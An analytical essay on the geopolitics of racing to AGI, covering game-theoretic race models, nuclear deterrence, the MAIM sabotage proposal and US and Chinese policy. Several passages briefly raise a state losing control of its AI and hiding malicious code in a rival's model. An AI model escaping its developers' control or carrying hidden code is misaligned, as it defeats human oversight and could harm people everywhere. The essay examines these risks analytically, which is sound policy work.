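*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses a simpler game. Two countries each choose either to keep a normal pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. They have equal chances of coming first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

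The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone: the improvement in its odds, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. The left side is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. These are our country's payoffs for two values of c:

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
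| Only we accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

When c is 10, we do better by accelerating whether or not the rival does. When c is 30, we do better at the normal pace as long as the rival keeps to it, so the race is a stag hunt.

In both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. No value of c changes this, because in the model one reckless country already causes all the extra danger. Abraham and colleagues say future work could relax this assumption. If a second reckless country added more than 20 to the expected harm, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

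### The "suicide region"

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the most extreme version of the argument. It places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both know AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. In this account, they would race even if catastrophe were likely, because they consider certain defeat worse.

The model behind this claim is in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Let π be the chance that AGI is safe, V the value of the prize, D the damage that a catastrophe does to each side, and I the cost of deployment. If the loser gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

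- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be. In the suicide region, this is true but the first line is still negative, so the state deploys even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

Suppose π is 50%, V is 50, D is 100 and I is 1. Deploying is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, and letting the rival deploy is worth −50. If D is 1,000 instead, deploying is worth −476 and letting the rival deploy is worth −500. Deploying is better by 24 in both cases.

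That comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would be worth 0. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if we wait. With D at 100, waiting is worth −50q, which is better than −26 if q is below 52%. With D at 1,000, that threshold rises to about 95%. So the size of the catastrophe affects the choice unless the rival is certain to deploy.

The paper's defence is that it describes a race already under way. But the model can't show whether Beijing or Washington is certain to deploy, because it assumes the answer.

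The commentary's point about defeat strengthens the case for racing. In the model, losing to a safe AGI is no worse than the present. If defeat were as bad as a catastrophe valued at −100, waiting would be worth −100q and would make sense only if q were below 26%. But a government would have to think that Chinese or American dominance was about as bad as catastrophe, and plenty of leaders might not.

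Fear of catastrophe can even push a state to deploy AI sooner if it trusts itself more than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI has a 55% chance of being safe and the rival's only 45%, the incentive to go first grows by a tenth of D, which is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000. The paper attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, each of whom has presented his company as safer or better than its competitors.

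### Which assumptions matter

All these models depend on first place being worth much more than second. In the suicide-region example, the rush to deploy disappears if the loser gets 48% of the prize. In the RAND game with c at 10, raising B from 20 to anything above 60 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If AGI's benefits spread quickly to everyone, rivals have much less reason to race.

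The suicide region also depends on the harm falling on everyone. If only the country that deployed AGI suffered, letting the rival go first would be worth 0 in the example, and deploying would still be worth −26. Each side would then prefer the other to take the risk. However, when Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which the harm falls mainly on whoever deploys, states still cut corners to win. They lost only the extra motive of stopping a reckless rival from going first.

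The assumption of a single race matters because, even if AGI arrives only once, countries make many decisions before then and can punish each other along the way. Abraham and colleagues model this as a series of rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. In one version, both countries keep the normal pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

This example uses the prisoner's dilemma from the table, with c at 10, and assumes that progress before AGI is worth the same at either pace. Breaking the agreement raises a country's payoff by 20 if AGI arrives in that round. But it also starts a permanent race, which lowers the payoff by 10 no matter when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in a round is 10%, the average gain is 2, which is less than the loss of 10 from the race. Breaking the agreement makes sense only when that chance is above 50%.

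This is more hopeful than the one-shot game, but each country must be able to tell when the other has accelerated. The assumption that the chance of AGI stays fixed also favors cooperation. If both countries can see that AGI is close, they can foresee the agreement collapsing, and the threat of a race becomes a somewhat weaker deterrent even before then.

Accidents could also interrupt the race. Abraham and colleagues suggest that small accidents might cause a public backlash and slow a country that had accelerated. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such "warning shots" will fail because they leave the prize for winning intact. This prediction again assumes that the rival can't be stopped.

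### Do AI developers actually behave this way?

If competition makes developers cut corners, they should test less when a rival catches up or announces a launch. Useful evidence would include records of how long each company planned to test a model and how long it actually did, compared with its rivals' release dates. Documents showing that managers waived a failed safety test for fear of a competitor would be stronger evidence. It would also help to know which developers cut corners, since Armstrong and colleagues would expect it from a leader whose rival is visibly close, and Stafford and colleagues from a capable developer that has fallen behind. Government programmes will be harder to check because they are likely to be secret.

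The public evidence in these sources is much less direct. Abraham and colleagues note that in 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, saying this was necessary to win the race to AGI. That shows he was in a hurry, but people can spend long hours on safety testing too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AGI safe, after both its leaders resigned. This is somewhat worrying, but it doesn't show how much testing OpenAI did before its next release, or whether a competitor prompted the decision.

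The paper also cites as evidence that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. Its model would predict that, but so would the much simpler explanation that the people in charge didn't believe the warnings.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) offers more recent evidence. A company that wants everyone to slow down but won't do so alone behaves much as these models predict. The article also quotes a post that gives reason to doubt the companies' sincerity. In it, Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

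A company trapped in a race should welcome a rule that also slows its rivals. OpenAI's opposition is therefore evidence, though weak, that it also wants to avoid oversight for ordinary commercial reasons. A company could sincerely want a general slowdown and still object to a state law that its Chinese competitors would be free to ignore.

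## The case that deterrence holds

Deterrence could remove the reasons for going first. A state that attacks a nuclear power risks destruction in return. If a state races to build superintelligence, its rivals may sabotage the project before it is finished. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with the threat of nuclear retaliation for decades. Deterrence by sabotage was proposed in 2025, and it would have to work between states that can also respond to sabotage with nuclear weapons.

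### Why retaliation removes the gain from attacking

In the simple game described earlier, a state that attacked a peaceful rival got 3 or more and its victim got 0. With a secure second strike, the victim can still destroy the attacker, so both end up with 0 whoever starts, and the first-strike advantage is zero. Attacking is then worth nothing, while holding back is worth 4p, where p is the chance that the rival also holds back. Even a state that is 99% sure its rival will attack does slightly better by waiting. Schelling's reciprocal fear no longer gives either state a reason to attack, because shooting first doesn't save it. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider this threat of retaliation a central reason the two superpowers never fought a total war.

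Whether deterrence holds depends on how many weapons survive an attack. Suppose a state has 620 warheads, which is close to outside estimates of China's arsenal, and an enemy with excellent AI destroys 95% of them. That leaves 31, each of which could hit a city.

To leave none, the attacker needs far better accuracy than 95%. This table assumes that each target survives or not independently of the others:

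| Separate targets | Average number that survive if 95% of attacks work | Accuracy needed for an even chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 96.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 620 | 31 | 99.9% |

A real arsenal presents an attacker with fewer targets than warheads, because one submarine or missile can carry several warheads. But this also makes missing a single submarine a much worse mistake, since all the warheads on it survive.

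Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think most leaders would refuse to attack without complete certainty. In their interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they imagine someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons. To attack, the president would have to believe this and then fire hundreds, perhaps thousands, of nuclear weapons, relying on a capability that nobody can test in advance.

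Their claim is partly about psychology, and simple arithmetic doesn't fully support it. Suppose, in the earlier formula for a worthwhile first strike, that the attacker loses 100 from retaliation and 1 from the strike itself. A 95% chance of destroying everything then makes an attack worthwhile for any prize above 6.3, so a purely calculating leader who trusted the 95% would attack for a fairly small prize. The stronger part of the argument is that he shouldn't trust it. If he thinks there is an even chance that the estimate is wrong, and that the strike would then fail, his chance of success drops to 47.5%. The prize would have to be worth more than 112, which is more than the damage from retaliation.

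An attacker could try to disable the command network that launches a rival's weapons instead of hunting the weapons one at a time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this possibility seriously because a cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy the remaining launchers. But testing such an attack on the real network could start a war. Some states have also arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British prime ministers write a "letter of last resort" for this purpose, and the Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system.

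### What the winner of a race could demand

The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack also limits how much a state's rivals can get by threatening it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters that Russia considers vital. Winter-Levy explains this as a "balance of nerves", in which the outcome depends less on who is stronger than on who will run a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea likewise resists pressure from two countries whose combined economies are about 1,000 times larger than its own.

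If superintelligence leaves this balance intact, the case for preventive attack is much weaker. Fearon's declining state fights because it expects to lose almost everything later. A state that will still be able to destroy its rival's cities can expect to keep its territory and government, so it has less reason to go to war over a data centre.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that if AI improves faster than states can adapt their nuclear forces, those forces could be vulnerable for periods. But they think military bureaucracies would take a long time to turn a technical breakthrough into a usable plan of attack, which would give the other side time to react. Pimpale (2026) is less confident, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undo mutual assured destruction. They disagree mostly about whether AI could find and disable hidden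 forces quickly enough.

### A leader who doubts his own forces

The same uncertainty that discourages an attacker may frighten the defender. If a leader with 620 warheads hears that AI can now track mobile missiles, he doesn't know whether 31 warheads would survive an attack or none. He may launch before he loses the means to retaliate.

A leader who launches nuclear missiles early wouldn't usually save his country, because the other side would fire back. Threatening to launch early makes more sense. If the enemy knows that he will fire as soon as his radars show incoming missiles, it will no longer think it can destroy his weapons in their silos. But radars can be wrong, and the threat works best when it leaves little time to check.

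Some invented numbers show why two sensible governments could both adopt a policy of firing on warning and regret it. Suppose each state faces a 1% yearly risk that its rival will try to disarm it. Firing on warning would cut that risk to 0.2% but add a 0.5% risk of an accidental nuclear war, which would destroy both states. A state that adopts the policy alone lowers its total risk to 0.7% and raises its rival's to 1.5%. The rival can then lower its own risk to 1.2% by copying the policy. Both states now face a 0.2% risk from deliberate attack and a 1% risk from accidents, for a total of 1.2%, compared with the 1% they faced at the start.

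Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could push states towards riskier nuclear postures and shorter response times even if it never makes a disarming strike possible. The arrangements they describe partly address this danger. A leader who has given submarine commanders sealed orders doesn't need to launch early to be sure of retaliating, and a state worried about its mobile missiles can build decoys or cover roads with netting. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also recommend that governments review their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and stop describing AI as a wonder weapon. These steps reduce the pressure to fire on warning, although a government that has just discovered a weakness may need years to fix it.

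### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to stop an AI race before it could threaten nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence without trying to stop it.

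A rival's superintelligence project threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. The rival might use the system to build weapons that make everyone else's forces useless, or it might lose control of the system, which could then kill people everywhere. A government that doubts the first possibility may still worry about the second.

This changes the rough calculation in the discussion of preventive attack. In that example, a doubtful government gave a rival's programme a 20% chance of bringing domination and an attack a 30% chance of stopping it, so attacking reduced its expected loss by about 0.03. If there is also a separate 20% chance that the rival loses control and the government loses its whole 0.6 share, attacking reduces the expected loss by (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6) × 0.3, or nearly 0.07. That is more than the expected loss of 0.05 from a 5% risk of nuclear retaliation.

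Threats to interfere could follow a ladder of increasingly severe steps:

1. Spying on the rival's AI projects.
2. Covert sabotage, for example by quietly spoiling the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power supply they use.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with a milder step gives the target a chance to back down and shows the saboteur whether that step is enough. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, predicts that the United States would threaten China with sabotage, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would threaten the United States in the same way. Russia matters because it has little chance of building superintelligence first.

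Hendrycks and colleagues think that states already have the means and motive to sabotage each other's AI projects, so a crude version of MAIM exists by default. To make it stable, states would have to explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would need to put data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack killed fewer people and looked less like the start of a war. They would also have to let rivals see some of what their projects were doing, and avoid protecting them so heavily that sabotage became impossible.

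Under that last condition, a government must leave one of its most valuable programmes open to attack. Nuclear deterrence similarly leaves each side's cities exposed, but states in a nuclear standoff protect the weapons they would retaliate with, while MAIM requires them to expose the technology itself.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that critics overstate the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, states would disrupt a dangerous project before it was finished, rather than punish a rival afterwards. They call this "preemption", although most such attacks would be preventive. They also see MAIM as a temporary measure that has to hold for some years, until states can build something more reliable.

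### Where the line is

Most progress in AI is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare the problem to "salami slicing". A country could add computing power and better models month by month, in steps too small to justify a response, and its rival would never have an obvious moment to act. Jason Ross Arnold also thinks states will find it much harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

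Hendrycks and his co-authors set the threshold for a bid for dominance at what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, and he expects such an effort to take months and to be visible from outside.

David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks this line is too close to the disaster. If the recursion takes only days or weeks, a rival may discover it too late. Moving the line back is hard because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to be better at programming is also better at AI research, whether or not its developer intended that. Developers also can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after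 training as people find better ways to use it.

He also finds the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to threaten. To avoid this problem, a state would have to threaten something it can already see, such as an ordinary data centre or a target outside AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what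 would get a jet shot down, but it would probably take more liberties if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

These examples show that a vague threat can restrain people who have room to stay well away from the line. AI developers have less room, because a company that stops far short of automated research also gives up ordinary commercial progress. A government that wants to keep its lead will also be tempted to find out how close to the line it can get.

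Vagueness also causes problems for the state watching its rival. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival has started an intelligence recursion. Spies would detect a real one 80% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 20% of the time when there was none. Of every 100 such situations, 8 would produce a correct alarm and 18 a false one, so more than two-thirds of alarms would be mistaken. A state that attacked on every alarm would usually hit a project that had not crossed the line. Those odds could justify early steps on the ladder, such as more spying or a private warning, but not missile strikes, which would do far more harm if the alarm were false.

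Abecassis would move the line much further back, to things outsiders can observe more easily, such as advanced chip factories or very large concentrations of computing power. That would make false alarms less common but would delay many harmless uses of AI.

### Whether sabotage does more than delay

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, is the best-known success of this kind of sabotage, but Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI projects may recover from sabotage even more easily. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. They can also switch off the power when they notice an attack on their hardware. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects,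 which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even effective sabotage might not deter a state. The state loses its programme whether it gives in or is successfully attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

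Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and sabotage succeeds 70% of the time. Racing is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20, while giving up is worth 0, so the state races. It would give up only if sabotage worked more than 90% of the time, or if its rival added a punishment with an expected harm above 20. Political scientists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the actor suffer even if it succeeds. Denial is usually steadier. If sabotage can't reliably stop a project, the saboteur will need to threaten targets outside AI, and MAIM becomes deterrence by punishment. Abecassis worries about this shift.

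However, the RAND argument assumes that giving up the race means giving up AI. Under MAIM, a state could keep building useful systems as long as it stayed below the line. If those systems are worth 30, and an attack would destroy the data centres that run them, holding back is worth 30 and racing is still worth 20. Deterrence then works with the same 70% success rate and no extra punishment, but only if rivals spare lawful projects and can easily tell them apart from the forbidden one.

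Hendrycks and Khoja give Rehman and colleagues another answer, which is that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because the threat makes that state spend money on protection and may push it towards less dangerous methods. They add that if the state ignores every warning, the others at least learn something about its intentions. This is reasonable, but it claims much less than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" implies, since slowing a determined rival does not assure that its project malfunctions.

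Delay could still matter a great deal in a close race, since a six-month setback wipes out a six-month lead. Delaney suggests that a saboteur could also hide malicious code in a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to let its own AI run anything military.

### Hidden and hardened computing

Wildeford and Delaney mention that a state expecting attacks could build data centres underground or spread training across many sites, either of which would make a strike less likely to succeed. They also describe an alternative policy in which the United States would harden its AI projects, keep rivals guessing about their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder.

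For now, large AI projects are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile, and a powerful state could block it for months or years. Protecting all this would take so much time and money that the project would fall behind its competitors.

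This advantage may not last. A reader of Delaney's essay observed that if the cost of training falls by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million after five years. Many organisations could afford that, and could fit the equipment in a building that would go unnoticed in satellite images. The leading developers would presumably use the savings to train bigger models. But if the cheap model is good enough to start an intelligence recursion, the biggest data centres matter less.

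Hendrycks and Khoja want states to keep their projects vulnerable on purpose, but states have other good reasons to secure them. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that terrorists could use advanced AI for hacking or making viruses, and computers that Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to criminals. Delaney's list of policies for supporters of MAIM includes avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is going on. Few security officials seem likely to agree to this, particularly since a rival could use the same access to steal the model.

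### The risk of war

The most serious objection to MAIM is that the nuclear deterrence it is supposed to protect could also deter the sabotage it relies on. To sabotage an American data centre, China would have to attack a nuclear power on its own territory. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might reasonably accept some risk of being dominated later rather than risk nuclear war now.

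Physical strikes would be worse. According to Delaney, China doesn't seem to have long-range missiles that the United States could recognise as conventional while they were in flight. The American president would have minutes to decide whether a missile heading for a data centre in Virginia carried a nuclear warhead. The top item on Delaney's list of possible attacks is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics across the continental United States and set AI back by years. It would work, but it clearly would not be a limited measure.

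The two arguments for deterrence are therefore in tension. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that retaliation will survive superintelligence, rivals have less to fear from a lead and less reason to risk striking a nuclear power. If they are wrong, rivals have strong reason to strike, but they have to do it while nuclear retaliation still works, and the target would use it against them. MAIM is most credible when the saboteur's actions are too limited to provoke a military response, which in practice means spying, theft and cyberattacks.

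Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this danger comes from the race itself. States would have poor information and fear sudden breakthroughs with or without MAIM. An agreed escalation ladder at least gives them other steps to take before they use missiles. This is a fair defence of planning ahead, but it doesn't make threats to take the higher steps more credible.

In December 2025 Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that sabotage occurred, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

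He divides the other 75% among three outcomes: a 30% chance that China never becomes worried enough, a 28% chance that it does but holds back, and about a 17% chance that it sabotages American projects and the United States refuses to stop. Many confrontations of this last kind would end without a war, but this dangerous outcome is still about two-thirds as likely as the successful one. The numbers are one person's judgement. One reader thought China much more likely to use cyberattacks, but unlikely to go as far as direct strikes. Another doubted that elderly Party leaders would ever be confident enough about superintelligence to risk a war over it.

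### Making preventive attack normal

MAIM is meant to stop a race by persuading governments that it is acceptable to attack a project before it has harmed anyone. Training a large AI model is now an ordinary business activity, while bombing a data centre would shock most of the world. Those attitudes would have to change for MAIM to work fully. Hendrycks and Khoja say this openly, and they expect norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" such projects "in the name of self-preservation". They compare the idea to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

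Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this description fits the state seeking total dominance, and that its rivals are only defending themselves. Their argument has some force if the state really is seeking dominance. But each government will decide for itself, often from bad information, whether a rival's project is a bid for dominance, and a government that is losing an ordinary commercial race would be tempted to see a threat to its survival.

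Nuclear deterrence has kept a simple rule that nobody fires nuclear weapons. MAIM would need a more complicated rule that allows states to attack some projects with some weapons at some times. If governments get used to cyberattacks on data centres, they will put more effort into preparing such attacks. Each side may then hold hidden access to the other's most important computers, which would revive Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

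The danger is smaller if a victim can still retaliate in kind. A state can base its cyber units away from the AI they protect, so it could lose its main AI project and still cripple its rival's. But if the best cyber weapons come to depend on the best AI, destroying a state's data centres would also destroy its ability to retaliate. MAIM would then lack the secure second strike that made nuclear deterrence stable.

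*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a more recent RAND paper, proposes deterring conflict by making AI harder to destroy. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. This resilience would make the United States less vulnerable to AI-fuelled conflict without requiring it to interrupt its own progress. Karl Mueller also co-wrote the earlier RAND commentary.

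Resilience fits second-strike logic better than MAIM does, because a state that can survive an attack has less need to move first. But resilience also makes a determined racer harder to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause panic. They are probably right if whoever finishes first could disarm everyone else. But if a state can survive finishing second, protecting a data centre gives its owner time to be careful and its rival little reason to attack.

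## The case for staying ahead

People who want the United States to stay ahead in AI doubt that a country could safely finish second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could dominate other countries and make his rule permanent, since robot soldiers and police would never join a coup. He admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, but he doesn't want to depend on their goodwill, citing their mass surveillance and their detention of a million Uyghurs.

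He thinks a fairly short lead would be enough to dominate. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Superintelligent AI could do decades of military research in a few years, so he expects a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner also takes seriously the danger that a country could lose control of its own AI. He argues that the leader can use part of its lead to work on safety. He imagines a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion, while researchers check that they can trust the new systems. A country that is two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably continue without the delay and accept the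 risk. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who knows it is far enough ahead also chooses complete safety.

He calls the alternative, a treaty, "fanciful". In the 1980s the superpowers could reduce their arsenals fairly safely because each still had thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built some more would have gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to cheat would have the only bombs. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a treaty on superintelligence would have the same weakness.

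He does expect a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. This deal faces Fearon's commitment problem, because the United States would make its promise just before gaining the power to break it. Rendall and colleagues also object that the plan assumes China would not attack first, and that an American monopoly could produce a dictator in Washington.

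A two-year lead leaves time for safety work, but it also gives the rival two years to realize that it is losing. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. A larger lead may therefore reduce the risk of an accident while raising the risk of a preventive attack.

### Getting through the uncertain years faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, favours speed for a different reason. In "Racing Toward Clarity", her essay in the Perry World House and RAND collection, she worries less about who reaches AGI first than about how long governments remain uncertain about each other. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell what their rivals have or how they would use it. The longer this lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She also expects AGI itself to help prevent miscalculation, for example by forecasting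 how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Her argument depends on how speed affects the yearly risk. If AGI is 20 years away, which is within her estimate of 15 to 30, and each year of uncertainty carries a 1% chance of war by miscalculation, the total risk is about 18%. If AGI arrives in 10 years and the yearly risk stays the same, the total falls to just under 10%. But if rushing doubles the yearly risk, the total is back at about 18%, and researchers have had half as long to make AGI safe.

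Kreps assumes that governments and companies would be moderately open, for example by publishing test results and letting others see how much computing power they use. She concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. She also accepts that AI forecasts could be wrong, and that leaders who trusted them too much might escalate a crisis by mistake.

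Her historical example weakens her argument. She describes 1945 to 1962 as a time of deep uncertainty, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the atomic bomb arrived at the beginning of that period. If AGI follows the same pattern, the dangerous years will begin when it arrives, so reaching it sooner won't end them.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser who writes in the same collection, thinks speed is the main danger. He says that by 2025, outside testing of a new model typically took a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better safety procedures explain part of the change, but points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have written policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. This is better evidence that competition makes companies cut corners than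 long working hours or resignations are. It also makes Kreps's openness look harder to achieve, since companies in such a hurry have less reason to show rivals their work.

### Speed as American policy

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States needs a lead in AI and should use that lead to work on safety. American policymakers have taken up the first point much more enthusiastically than the second. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project-like programme in 2024 wanted the country to acquire AGI first. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, applied similar thinking to the AI it can already buy.

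Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the policy in a memo of 9 January, the Department of War's AI strategy (2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes it as one of three coordinated memos, which Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January. In the memo, under the heading "Speed Wins", he tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk or define "imperfect alignment", which could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a targeting system that picks out the wrong building.

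Hegseth wants the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. He also orders officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes testing and certification. This could mean removing whatever delays the tests, or it could mean that the tests themselves are the blockers. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second reading. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't set by law, so tests that Congress has made compulsory should survive. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called barriers in this area "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

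There is a reasonable case for some of this. Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, who runs the department's research, thinks it has used too little AI for years. If an AI system writes a bad supply report, somebody can correct it the next day, and the department will learn more by using the system than by studying it for two years. But Hegseth's seven priority projects also include AI agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and a mistaken strike can't be undone. Hegseth's memo applies the same preference for speed to both uses. He orders the department to measure how quickly and widely it uses AI and how this affects missions, but he doesn't order a separate count of failures.

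Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, while he was playing down calls for a slowdown, that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". They also cite a New York Times report from that week, in which he said the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI. They find that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

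The US government doesn't always act as though coming second to China would be a disaster. It has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, and now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. If it fully shared Aschenbrenner's fears, it probably wouldn't allow these sales.

### Whether China is racing

China wants to be strong in AI. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. But neither goal requires China to build superintelligence before the United States does.

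Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say Chinese leaders don't talk or act, at least in public, as though they were trying to win. They draw on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor what is known of its investment supports the idea that it is racing. He thinks people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of that narrative.

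This public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, and it reveals little about what the Chinese military is doing with more ordinary AI. It also doesn't quite refute Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that China was not yet taking AGI seriously but would do so as the technology improved, for instance when AI began to automate software engineering. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. If so, one of the events he expected to change China's attitude has arguably happened, and there is still no obvious Chinese race to build AGI. That counts somewhat against his forecast, although governments can be slow to react.

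### Whether racing produces a useful lead

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept for the sake of argument much of what supporters of racing believe, and still conclude that racing is a mistake. Among other things, they doubt that the winner's advantage would be large. AI may improve through many small steps, none of them decisive. A country at the thirtieth step might dominate one at the fifteenth but not one at the twenty-ninth, so reaching AGI first could bring little advantage if a competitor gets there soon afterwards.

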